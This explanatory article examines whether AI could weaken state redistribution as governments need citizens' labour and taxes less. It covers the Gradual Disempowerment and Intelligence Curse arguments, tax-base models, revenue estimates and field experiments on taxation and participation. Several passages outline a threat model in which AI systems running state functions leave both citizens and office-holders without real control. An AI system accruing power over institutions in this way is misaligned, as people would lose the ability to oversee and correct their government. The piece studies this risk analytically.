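# How redistribution through the state could weaken as governments need people's work and taxes less

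## Why redistribution might depend on governments needing people

Redistribution means the taxes, cash transfers and public services that make the distribution of living standards differ from the distribution of market income, which is what people earn from work and property before taxes and government benefits. All rich countries redistribute on a large scale, mostly through pensions, schools, health care and benefits for people out of work. Some researchers argue that governments do so partly because they depend on citizens for things like taxes, labour and soldiers, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence while leaving the state at least as rich.

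Two invented households, each with two children at school, show how redistribution works over a year.

| | Household living on a wage | Household living on shares and property |
|---|---|---|
| Market income | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Income taxes | −6,000 | −80,000 |
| Cash transfers (child benefit) | +3,000 | 0 |
| Services in kind (school, health care) | +19,000 | +19,000 |
| Living standard | 46,000 | 139,000 |

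Services in kind are those the government supplies directly instead of sending money, and the table lists them at their cost. The richer household has almost seven times the market income of the poorer one, but after taxes, transfers and services, its living standard is about three times as high.

Now suppose AI takes over the job in the poorer household. The wage and the taxes on it fall to zero. The richer household owns part of the companies that sell the AI, and its income rises to 300,000. If the government still taxes that household at 40%, it collects 120,000, compared with the 86,000 it used to collect from both households. It could replace all 24,000 of the poorer household's lost take-home pay and still have 10,000 more for everything else than it had before.

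Redistribution could still fail if the government lacks the capacity, for instance because the extra income went to a company abroad that it cannot tax. It could also fail if the government lacks the willingness. In that case the government receives the 120,000, but whoever controls the budget might spend it on data centres, weapons or themselves. The argument about AI is mainly about willingness, on the assumption that the money will exist.

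### What citizens can withhold or threaten

Politicians may redistribute because they think it is right. They may also do it because citizens have leverage, meaning something they can withhold or threaten in order to make a government respond. Leverage comes in five forms.

- Taxes. People can evade them, refuse them, or take their money and themselves elsewhere. A government that lives on wages and sales also loses revenue when its population grows poorer or less skilled, without anyone protesting.
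- Work. Workers can strike, slow down or emigrate. They include the state's own clerks, nurses and tax inspectors, without whom a minister's orders stay on paper.
- Military service. Recruits can dodge the draft, and soldiers can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd.
- Votes. Where elections are free, citizens can remove the people in office.
- Revolt. Citizens can threaten riots, occupations or an overthrow. This works in countries without elections too, though it is dangerous for those who try it.

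A government needs taxes, work and military service to function, so people can hurt it directly by withholding them, whereas a vote against it has force only if other people honour the result. A president who loses an election leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers treat the result as binding. If the president could run the country without those officials and soldiers, their refusal to cooperate would matter less, so someone worried about AI's effect on work may also come to worry about elections.

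### The argument, premise by premise

Different authors put the case differently, but its skeleton is this:

1. Automation moves income, and so government revenue, from wages to the owners of AI and other capital.
2. States redistribute partly because they need their citizens' taxes, work and military service.
3. AI can replace what citizens supply without demanding comparable concessions.
4. Elections, courts and legal rights will not sustain redistribution once the need is gone.

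If all four hold, redistribution weakens even as the means to pay for it grow.

The effect on redistribution depends on how much "partly" covers in premise 2. If governments' need for citizens explains most of what welfare states do, losing it would be a disaster for anyone without capital, but if it explains only a tenth, most pensions and schools would survive. Premise 3 makes two claims, one about what machines can do and one about bargaining. Rulers have often replaced troublesome subjects with foreign mercenaries or migrant labour, but these were people who wanted pay and sometimes rights. The argument assumes that an AI system will do the work without demanding either. Premise 4 is needed because people in democracies keep their votes when they lose their jobs, so the argument must explain why a jobless majority would not simply vote itself an income.

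Nothing in the four premises sets a date, and they are compatible with years of generous payments before any decline.

### States that run on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the case. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. AI safety researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what people want it to do. The paper applies the term to institutions, so a state is aligned to the degree that its actions satisfy human preferences.

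Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of this alignment. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because large institutions have always needed human participation to function. A state staffed and financed by people has to keep enough of them alive, educated and reasonably cooperative, whether or not its constitution requires it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to underrate because nobody has ever observed a state without it.

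Their chapter on states describes how governments depend on people for taxes, security and law. Taxes on citizens' earnings fund the government. Police officers and soldiers carry out its orders, and can refuse to. People also draft, interpret and apply its laws, which gives them many chances to use their judgement or refuse. AI could take over each of these roles. Revenue would come from automated production, surveillance and force would need fewer people, and politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Officials might come to see human decision-making as a source of delay or a security risk. The loss of implicit alignment would therefore weaken explicit alignment too, as elections continued but had less and less influence over what the state did.

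David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, put the argument more bluntly to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He says Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best available way to achieve growth, and that moral enlightenment had little to do with it.

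Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI economy to replace people's lost wages would shift the burden of supporting them from the economy to the state. In the example above, the poorer household received 22,000 of its 46,000 from the government, in cash and services. Once the government replaces the household's wage, it provides all 46,000, just when it has lost a reason to do so. The paper describes the economy, culture and the state as reinforcing one another in this way, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape policy and opinion.

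Duvenaud also sees a problem in how citizens would behave if most of them lived on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that their only way to get ahead would be to press the government for more, so many would become something like full-time activists. If the total sum is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss, and people have less reason to want their neighbours educated, organised and free to speak. Duvenaud admitted that citizens might instead persuade the government to increase the total, so this part of his case is no "slam-dunk". But he expects that governments would not tolerate mass agitation by people with nothing else to do, and would restrict it because they no longer needed those people to be free to move about and go to work.

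People might not become poor at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Duvenaud accepts that people could have cheap goods and good services for a long time. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again, and housing and feeding people means giving up something that others value more.

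### Why a rich state might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that "powerful actors" look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring them a return, usually in taxes or profits, and people affect whether they stay in power, through votes or credible threats. These actors are large organisations, such as states, companies and bureaucracies, with enough resources to shape the world around them. The curse is that actors with general-purpose AI would "lose their incentives to invest in people".

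The name plays on the resource curse, the disputed finding that wealth in oil or minerals worsens a country's politics or growth. Drago and Laine rely heavily on the comparison with oil states, but the mechanism they describe can stand without it. A government with a diversified economy collects more when its citizens produce more, so it builds schools, universities and roads, keeps courts that protect property, and pays for a safety net that lets people take risks. Citizens who prosper this way gain bargaining power from their output as well as their votes, and sometimes win things that cost the state more than they return. Drago and Laine define labour-replacing AI as AI that leaves human work without significant market value across the vast majority of tasks people now do for wages. Such AI would break the link between what citizens produce and what the government collects. Governments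 would tax the companies that make and use AI, and a better-educated population would add nothing to tax revenue.

*The Intelligence Curse* uses schoolteachers as an example. It accepts the common reply to fears about automation, that parents will always want a human in the classroom, but calls it irrelevant because the state would lose its reason to fund the school. The same goes for any service that people value but could no longer pay for themselves.

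Drago and Laine give several reasons why governments might not tax AI companies and distribute the money. One is that governments may struggle to afford a broad basic income. Public debts are high, interest rates have risen, and in the economic models they cite, growth fast enough to fund it would arrive only with general-purpose robots. The reason closest to this section's argument is competition between countries. Much of the money would have to come from AI developers, and a country that taxed them to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. Drago and Laine also cite a history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*. It traces every large past reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemic, and on its account deliberate political choice has almost never produced one.

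The social contract chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* says that states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries because of liberal and individualist ideas after the Enlightenment, growing wealth and better technology, and because doing so benefited the states themselves. AI should help with wealth and technology, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict, but it would clearly remove the benefit to states. The chapter acknowledges that cultures and institutions have great inertia, but argues that incentives win in the long run because states compete and those with uncompetitive arrangements lose out. One example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron could equip whole armies of foot soldiers, so power spread and economic inequality fell.

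In the same chapter, Drago and Laine consider the hope that abundance will make the problem easy to solve, since a very rich state could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny share of its wealth. They agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit, and that people without power should worry about how long any comfortable arrangement will last.

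### Whether the people at the top keep control

Both works, then, predict that governments will serve their citizens less once they no longer need them. They differ on who gains. Drago and Laine foresee the disempowerment of the "vast majority", with companies, states and the owners of capital taking nearly everything. They expect people to stay in charge of these organisations at least for a while. In their best case without reform, society resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone benefits from the machines but nobody born without capital can change much. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy. Drago and Laine mention human extinction only as the very worst case.

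Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose power too. As AI systems do more of the state's work, politicians as well as citizens could lose influence over its decisions. Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that their argument about states describes power concentrating in a few people's hands but gives little reason to think those people would lose it too. Kulveit replied in the comments that people with formal power may not keep real power. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in what they charged and could use the revenue, but now he has almost no say. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution, with its nominal head approving what they propose. The alternative, systems personally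 loyal to a president, would amount to dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight it.

Another commenter thought the example proved something else, since English kings gave up their powers after a civil war, the execution of one king and the deposition of another, and so must have noticed the loss. Duvenaud's favourite example is a less violent one, the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, but mostly failed to share in the wealth those industries created.

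Drago and Laine disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about who would have to be persuaded for redistribution to continue. In Drago and Laine's account, some people could order a generous pension but have no reason to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which a president might sincerely want the pension paid but find that ordering it no longer makes much difference.

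## How automation moves the tax base from wages to capital

The first premise, that automation moves income and government revenue from wages to the owners of capital, is the easiest of the four to quantify. A tax base is whatever a government taxes, such as incomes, purchases or property. Wages are the largest tax base in most rich countries, so a fall in the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, could cost governments money even while the economy grows.

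### What governments tax now

In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on labour raise about half of tax revenue and taxes on consumption another 30%, according to Mint's *How to share the AI windfall*. Taxes on companies, capital and property raise the rest. The United States has no national consumption tax and relies more on taxing labour.

Estimates of how much US federal revenue comes from taxing labour depend on whether they include the income tax people pay on investments. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes (the charges on wages that help fund pensions and health care for the old) supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief that the American research organisation RAND published in November 2026. But people also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, rent and capital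 gains. Excluding the tax on those, the brief puts labour's share at 65%. An earlier RAND working paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), attributed the full 84% to labour.

The Economist puts labour's share of federal taxes at about three-quarters, in an article that Hindustan Times also published as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*. Brookings' *Future tax policy* gives the same fraction and credits it to a congressional report with data for 2023. The different year may explain a little of the gap between this figure and two-thirds, but most of it probably comes from how each source divides the income tax between labour and capital. That division takes judgement, since a lawyer who owns her practice earns her pay and her profit as one sum. For the argument about leverage, two-thirds is the more useful figure, because shareholders owe tax on dividends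 whether or not they have a job. All these figures are federal, and states also raise a good deal from sales taxes, so labour's share of all American taxes is probably smaller.

Moving income from labour to capital reduces government revenue only if the government taxes capital more lightly. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the top American rates as 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Comparing these rates separately can mislead, because a dollar of profit that bore both the corporate tax and the top capital gains tax would lose about 40 cents, more than the 37 cents that the top income tax rate takes from a dollar of salary.

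Most capital income escapes at least some tax. Pension accounts and charitable endowments shelter much of it, shareholders owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and companies can deduct the cost of new equipment quickly. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that the federal government would collect 15% of capital income from AI. They assume that half of this income would come from new investments that only just cover their cost of finance, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at 28%. They then reduce the 19% average to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% on their income as a whole.

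### A falling share and a falling amount

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital income. The government taxes wages at a fixed rate of 35% and capital income at a fixed rate of 15%.

| | Starting point | Labour share falls to 50% | Output triples and labour share falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 50 | 240 |
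| Tax on wages | 21 | 17.5 | 21 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 7.5 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 27 | 25 | 57 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 27% | 25% | 19% |
| Labour's part of revenue | 78% | 70% | 37% |

Every percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital costs this government 0.2% of output, because the two tax rates are 20 points apart. In the middle column, where nothing else changes, revenue falls from 27 to 25. The government must borrow, raise taxes or cut spending, for example by dismissing nurses. Economic growth of 8% would have covered the loss.

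In the last column, revenue has more than doubled, although it has fallen from 27% of output to 19%. The government could double every pension and school budget and still have 3 left over. But at these tax rates it can't keep pensioners level with the owners of capital, whose income has grown sixfold. Doubling a budget also may not double the service if doctors and buildings have become more expensive.

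A fall in tax revenue threatens what the government already provides, while a fall in revenue as a share of output threatens to leave people who depend on the government further behind everyone else. People often don't distinguish between the two when they say that AI will "destroy the tax base". The falling share is much easier to fix, at least in theory. Raising the tax on capital income in the last column from 15% to 25% would bring revenue to 81, which is 27% of output again.

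With the higher capital tax, labour's share of revenue falls further, from 37% to 26%. The tax keeps government revenue from shrinking relative to the economy, but it also leaves the government less dependent on wage-earners than if it had kept its tax rates unchanged. If governments look after people because they need their taxes, this weakens their reason to do so.

### Why wage taxes run out

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), ask how a government should tax as the economy approaches transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. Korinek held an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic when the Brookings Institution published the working paper. Brookings said Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. The Economist has since described him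 as "of Anthropic". Some of the paper's advice would suit an AI company, particularly its advice against taxing ordinary returns on AI investment early on, but it rests on results that economists published in the 1970s.

Their limit on wage taxes comes from a standard model in which a share α of income goes to capital and the remaining 1 − α to labour. People work less when the government takes more of their pay, and a number ε measures how strongly they react: if take-home pay falls by 1%, they work about ε per cent less. A higher tax rate therefore brings in more from each hour of work but leaves fewer hours to tax. The rate that raises the most money is

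τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

and the revenue it raises, as a share of output, is

R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Suppose ε is 0.5. With a labour share of 60%, the revenue-maximising rate is 77%, and it brings in 46% of output. With a labour share of 20% the rate rises to 91% but the revenue falls to 18% of output, and with a labour share of 5% even a rate of 98% brings in less than 5%. The rate climbs because discouraging work does little damage to output once machines produce most of it. Revenue shrinks anyway, since a government can't take more than the whole of wages, and wages have become a sliver of the economy. As the capital share tends to one, the most that labour taxes can raise tends to zero as a share of output. (These are ceilings. Nobody is proposing a 98% income tax.)

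The result concerns only labour's share of income. Korinek and Lockwood point out that total earnings could rise or fall if AI also made the economy much larger. The labour share also need not fall close to zero. Dynan and colleagues cite earlier work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that capital's share might settle well below 100% even with nearly complete automation.

### Taxing purchases, rents and the machines themselves

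Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour becomes less important, but people still do nearly all the consuming. They argue that a government that can no longer fund itself from wage taxes should then turn to consumption taxes, which tax income from any source when people spend it. A consumption tax at a constant rate works like a wage tax combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. If it adds 25% to prices, it is equivalent to taking 20% of both.

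The advantage of a consumption tax over a tax on capital income is that it doesn't reduce the return on saving. Someone with 1,000 can spend it now or invest it at 5% and spend 1,050 next year. With a 25% tax on purchases, she can buy goods worth 800 today or 840 next year, so waiting still earns her 5%. A 20% tax on investment income would cut her return to 4%, and she and others like her would invest less.

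Today, high taxes discourage work, which limits how much a government can redistribute. In a model where nobody works, this limit disappears. The government could set a very high consumption tax, return the money in equal payments and bring everyone's consumption as close to equality as it liked without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade the tax, trade on the black market or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood accept that this would limit consumption taxes, and they would then tax ordinary capital income too, as a second-best way to redistribute. They calculate that replacing all American taxes with one proportional consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%. That figure doesn't show whether people would react politically to such a tax as they do to a tax on their pay.

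Economists distinguish profit that was needed to get an investment made from profit that was not. Imagine a data centre that costs 100 million and whose investors require 8 million a year to compensate them for waiting and for the risk. That 8 million is the normal return, and taxing it will mean fewer data centres. If the owner earns 20 million a year because no competitor has a comparable dataset, the other 12 million is rent. The government could take most of the rent and the data centre would still be worth building. Land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and monopoly power can all produce rents.

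Rents are hard to tell apart from normal returns. A company that earns 20% may be the only survivor of ten equally risky ventures, in which case its high profit is partly the reward investors expected for backing all ten. Economists have long recommended taxing rents, but governments do little of it. Korinek and Lockwood write that the gain from separating rents from normal returns has seemed limited because capital's share of output is only about a third. The gain would grow with that share. In their model, a government that can't separate the two at all should set a higher tax on the combined income than it would on normal returns alone.

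In the second stage, even consumption taxes fail. AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all the income, so people's purchases make up only a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an AI entity that owns all the capital, spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live on whatever the government takes from it in tax. The government must then choose between taxing more now and leaving more capital to grow, much as a forest owner decides how much timber to cut.

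Suppose that, after the AI's own spending, a capital stock of 1,000 grows to 1,200 within a year. A 20% tax yields 240 but leaves 960, so the stock shrinks. A 4% tax yields 48 and leaves 1,152. Nine years later, the 4% tax yields more each year, about 171 compared with 166, and the gap keeps widening. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year, and doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals. But if people care more about evening out consumption over time, which Korinek and Lockwood regard as the realistic case, the best rate in an economy like this one is about 11%.

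All of this concerns a government's capacity to tax and redistribute. The models assume a planner who sets taxes to make people as well off as possible and can collect a tax from an entity that owns the whole economy. They don't explain why such an entity would pay, or why the people in charge would pass the money on.

### The estimates of 2026

Several groups have tried to estimate what less extreme automation would do to today's budgets.

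RAND simulated a loss of 10% of employment in the United States, varying whether the displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. It describes the four combinations as extreme end points. With monopoly prices and new jobs, the government gains, because revenue from labour taxes holds up and revenue from business taxes rises by 0.8% of GDP. With monopoly prices and no new jobs, labour taxes fall by 1.5% of GDP and business taxes rise by only 0.2%, a net loss of 1.3%. If AI companies have to compete on price, they would pass the savings on to customers. Prices in general could then fall, because the work of managers, accountants and lawyers goes into the cost of almost everything. Profits and tax receipts would shrink with them, while the government's debt stayed the same in dollars.

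RAND expects AI to affect highly paid office workers first, and the top tenth of earners pay 76% of federal individual income tax. RAND thinks that if a tenth of the high earners lost their jobs, the fiscal shock would be comparable to a recession, with more people claiming benefits as tax receipts fell.

The Economist did a simpler calculation, cutting the labour share in each country by ten percentage points and holding spending constant relative to GDP. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, are barely affected. Italy's budget deficit could more than double as a share of GDP, France and Germany do nearly as badly, and the United States suffers a smaller but still significant loss. Italy would lose $90 billion a year in revenue and need another $200 billion to replace the lost earnings, together about 10% of its GDP. The lost revenue alone is about 3% of GDP. In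 the worked example above, a ten-point shift reduced revenue by 2% of GDP, so Italy's loss is what we would expect if its tax rates on labour and capital were about 30 points apart.

The tax base can shift from wages to capital even if nobody loses their job. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) built a model of the European Union's 27 countries in which everyone stays employed. AI lets machines do tasks that people used to do, and each newly automated task at first costs 20% less. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Workers move to the remaining tasks and their wages rise, but labour's share of income still falls because in each sector it equals the share of tasks that people perform.

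Although the European economy grows by 12% in this scenario, the primary deficit, which excludes interest on the debt, worsens by nearly 1% of value added (roughly, of GDP). This assumes that public services expand as much as people want them to as they grow richer. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from taxing capital more lightly than labour. Rising wages also make nurses and teachers more expensive to employ (Baumol's cost disease), but this adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Slovakia's and Greece's deficits worsen by over three times as much as those of the Netherlands and Luxembourg, mainly because the gap between labour and capital taxes varies by country.

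If governments instead keep the quantity of public services unchanged, the deficit falls by 1.5% of value added. Services could grow by 7.3% without straining the budget, less than the 11.3% people would want. If foreigners own the new machines, the budget can worsen even if services don't grow, because income that leaves the country escapes at least the consumption tax.

Dynan and colleagues get much more favorable results for the United States over 30 years. They start from Congressional Budget Office projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than that. If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth, debt ends up 49 points lower, because that group pays higher tax rates.

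In the most disruptive scenario, annual productivity growth rises by one percentage point, 6% of workers are permanently displaced, and owners of capital in the richest fifth receive all the gains. GDP is 35% higher after 30 years, but the improvement in the debt ratio is 49 points, the same as in the scenario with half the extra growth. If the government collected the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on their income generally, instead of the assumed 15% on capital, the improvement would be 94 points and the debt ratio would fall below its present level. The shift from labour to capital therefore adds about 45% of a year's GDP to government debt, and this comparison isolates its effect more cleanly than any other estimate here.

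John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the Congressional Budget Office's baseline. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) gives their main findings. In that scenario, the economy grows by 3.3% a year, as Axios reports, and labour's share of income falls. With slow AI growth, revenue hardly changes. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* summarises a separate Budget Lab estimate, in which strong productivity reduces the annual deficit by 1.6% of GDP, but by only half as much once labour-market disruption is included.

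### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using different measures. Iselin and Nunn report revenue in dollars, RAND and Bastani and colleagues report flows as a percentage of GDP, and Dynan and colleagues report the level of debt after three decades. A government can collect $216 billion more and still collect a smaller share of GDP, as in the last column of the table above.

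Debt falls by 39 points in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, with 30 of those points coming from public spending growing more slowly than GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. American law ties the pensions of people already retired to prices, so those pensions would fall behind as wages rose. Higher incomes would also push some families above the income limit for public health insurance, and budgets for defence, roads and research would shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would see this as a continuation of present policy, and note that Congress has usually kept much of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

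This makes the American result similar to the European one. Bastani and colleagues find that the budget improves when services stay fixed and worsens when they grow with demand. In both models, most of the apparent fiscal benefit from AI comes from the state doing less relative to the size of the economy. A treasury could therefore report healthier finances for decades while pensioners and patients fell steadily further behind.

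The estimates also make different assumptions about growth and jobs. The Economist changes only how income is divided, which suits a question about ratios. RAND's result depends on whether displaced workers find new work. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a Washington think tank that promotes technology, argues that they will, and that the tax base would erode only after a dramatic and lasting fall in the labour share. ITIF may well be right about jobs, but in the European model revenue lags behind output even with full employment and rising wages. Workers who find new jobs keep paying income tax, but profits can still grow faster than pay.

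The sources agree that the size of the revenue loss depends on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, which legislatures set. Short of transformative AI, a rich country losing revenue could narrow that gap, provided it could still tax the capital income.

### What shows up in the data so far

American companies' pre-tax profits grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to The Economist, while taxes on those profits fell sharply. This shows that capital income can grow quickly without raising the tax collected on it. But it is weak evidence that income is shifting from labour to capital, because wages can rise alongside profits. Part of the fall in tax came from a change in the law that lets companies deduct more of their investment from their taxable profits. A company that deducts the whole cost of its servers this year can't deduct it again later, so some of the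 missing revenue may only be delayed.

Labour's share of income has moved little. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, observed in the 1960s that income had long been split about two to one between labour and capital. America's labour share has since fallen on some measures, but his observation has mostly held up, according to Mint. The Economist estimates that American businesses and consumers spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, which is still small compared with a total labour bill of $16 trillion.

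The large employment losses in these studies are assumptions or forecasts. RAND's figure of 10 to 15% of working hours concerns the next 15 years, and the CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. Neither is evidence that AI has already reduced the number of wage-earners enough to noticeably affect a national budget.

Governments have so far become more dependent on taxing people's pay, even though AI could move the tax base toward capital. In 1950 American businesses and individuals each paid roughly half of federal taxes, but by 2024 individuals paid 84% through income and payroll taxes. Personal income taxes and social security contributions also make up a high and rising share of revenue across the OECD.

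## Whether paying taxes gives citizens influence over government

If governments listen to people partly because they need their money, a government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen. Political scientists use the term "fiscal bargaining" for rulers granting influence or services to obtain taxes. In 1215, for example, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which barred him from levying certain payments without the kingdom's "general consent". But it isn't obvious why a ruler with soldiers would ask for consent at all. There are several possible reasons, and AI would not affect them all equally.

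### Why a ruler might concede anything to taxpayers

In a formal model published by Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien in 1985, a ruler wants both to raise revenue and to decide policy. Taxpayers who dislike the policy can hide what the ruler taxes, move it or produce less of it. The more the tax base shrinks in response, the more say taxpayers get over policy.

Suppose a king taxes wealth at 30%, and his two subjects, a landowner and a merchant, have 100 each. The king wants to fight a war that is worth 10 to him, but both subjects oppose it. If he fights, the landowner still pays 30 because he can't hide his fields, but the merchant ships half his stock abroad and pays only 15. The king would lose 15 in revenue, more than the war is worth to him, so he gives it up. He would have fought if both subjects had been landowners, or if the war had been worth 20 to him. People have influence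 when they can move their wealth out of the ruler's reach, and that influence is limited by how much revenue they can withhold.

Nothing in this model favours the poor. The merchant might use his influence to lower his own taxes, or to stop the king from feeding the landless. Fiscal bargaining can explain redistribution only where ordinary people supply much of the revenue and could withhold it.

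No state can afford to put an inspector behind every taxpayer. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi argues that states rely instead on "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which most people pay without being chased because they think the government keeps its promises and their neighbours are paying too. They also know that the government punishes some of those who don't pay. A government that breaks its promises has to spend more on inspectors and courts to raise the same amount, so taxpayers can have influence even if they cannot hide their wealth.

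Lucy Martin, a political scientist, focuses instead on how people feel about being taxed. People tend to mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount, which psychologists call loss aversion. A tax takes income that people have earned and think of as theirs, so they get angrier when a leader wastes it than when a leader wastes oil money. In Martin's laboratory experiments in Uganda, taxation increased people's willingness to punish leaders by 12%, and by 30% in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. Taxation changes what citizens want and makes them watch the government more closely, but they still need a vote, a protest or some other means of exerting power over the ruler.

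### A first tax in Kananga

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the country redrew its provinces in 2015, Kananga's provincial government lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to the finance minister, 40% of its revenue. The governor turned to the property tax, which hardly any residents had ever paid. This was roughly the reverse of the AI argument, because the government lost rents and sought money from its citizens instead.

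*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compared 356 neighbourhoods after the government chose at random which ones its tax collectors would visit first. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry to pay. The campaign raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. Collectors received a bonus worth 18% of what they brought in, which gives some idea of how expensive it is to collect taxes from people who aren't used to paying.

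Weigel then recorded who attended town hall meetings with officials or took an anonymous evaluation of the government to a drop box downtown. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do either, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Weigel measured these effects an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that they were fading.

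People who had paid the tax took part no more often than people whom the collectors had registered but who had not paid. If taxpayers speak up because they feel the loss, those who paid should have taken part more. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, since people who haven't paid yet can still offer to pay in return for something. Most speakers at the meetings asked for public works or more say in politics in exchange for paying in future. One asked "why should we pay?" when the government was doing nothing about erosion.

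One problem with the bargaining explanation is that people who had already paid also came to the meetings, though they had nothing left to withhold that year. Many of those who had not paid were probably short of cash rather than holding out for a better deal. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was better at collecting taxes than they had thought, and people have more reason to engage with a more capable government. Only the comparison between neighbourhoods is experimental, because who paid within a neighbourhood was not random. Weigel's attempts to correct for this give very imprecise results.

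The experiment shows that people demanded more from the government when the state tried to tax them, but this doesn't establish whether the government gave them more. The ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in poorer countries, adds that a first-ever tax campaign can't show whether the effect wears off once people are used to being taxed.

### Paying a tax and knowing where the money comes from

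In *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, Paler (2012) tried to separate the effect of taxes from the effect of knowing more about the budget. The experiment included 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends on oil, gas and central government transfers. Half of them paid a simulated tax of 4,000 rupiah from money they had been given and heard that taxes supplied a substantial share of the district's revenue (a share the script called hypothetical). The others paid nothing and heard how much of the revenue came from windfalls (oil, gas and central transfers).

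Afterwards, 81% of the tax group wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% of the windfall group. The tax had much less effect on what people did. Everyone received a postcard on which they could tell the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better, and nearly four in five people in each group took it to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away. The tax group used the cards more often to demand better government among people whom Paler had not told how the district spent its money, but the tax made no detectable difference among those who had been told. Telling the windfall group about the spending increased their demand for change by 7 percentage points, about as much as the tax did among those who had not been told.

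Paler's results also conflict with Martin's explanation. People who feel a loss should be more willing to gamble to win the money back, but the tax group was not. Instead, the tax group saw the budget differently. Its members thought taxes supplied about 38% of it, compared with about 10% in the windfall group, and were 4 percentage points more likely to say that the money belonged to citizens. FORRT's entry on *Keeping the Public Purse*, the journal version of the study, lists a re-analysis that reproduced seven of eight claims from the original data. This re-analysis checked the calculations, but nobody has yet shown that villagers elsewhere would respond in the same way.

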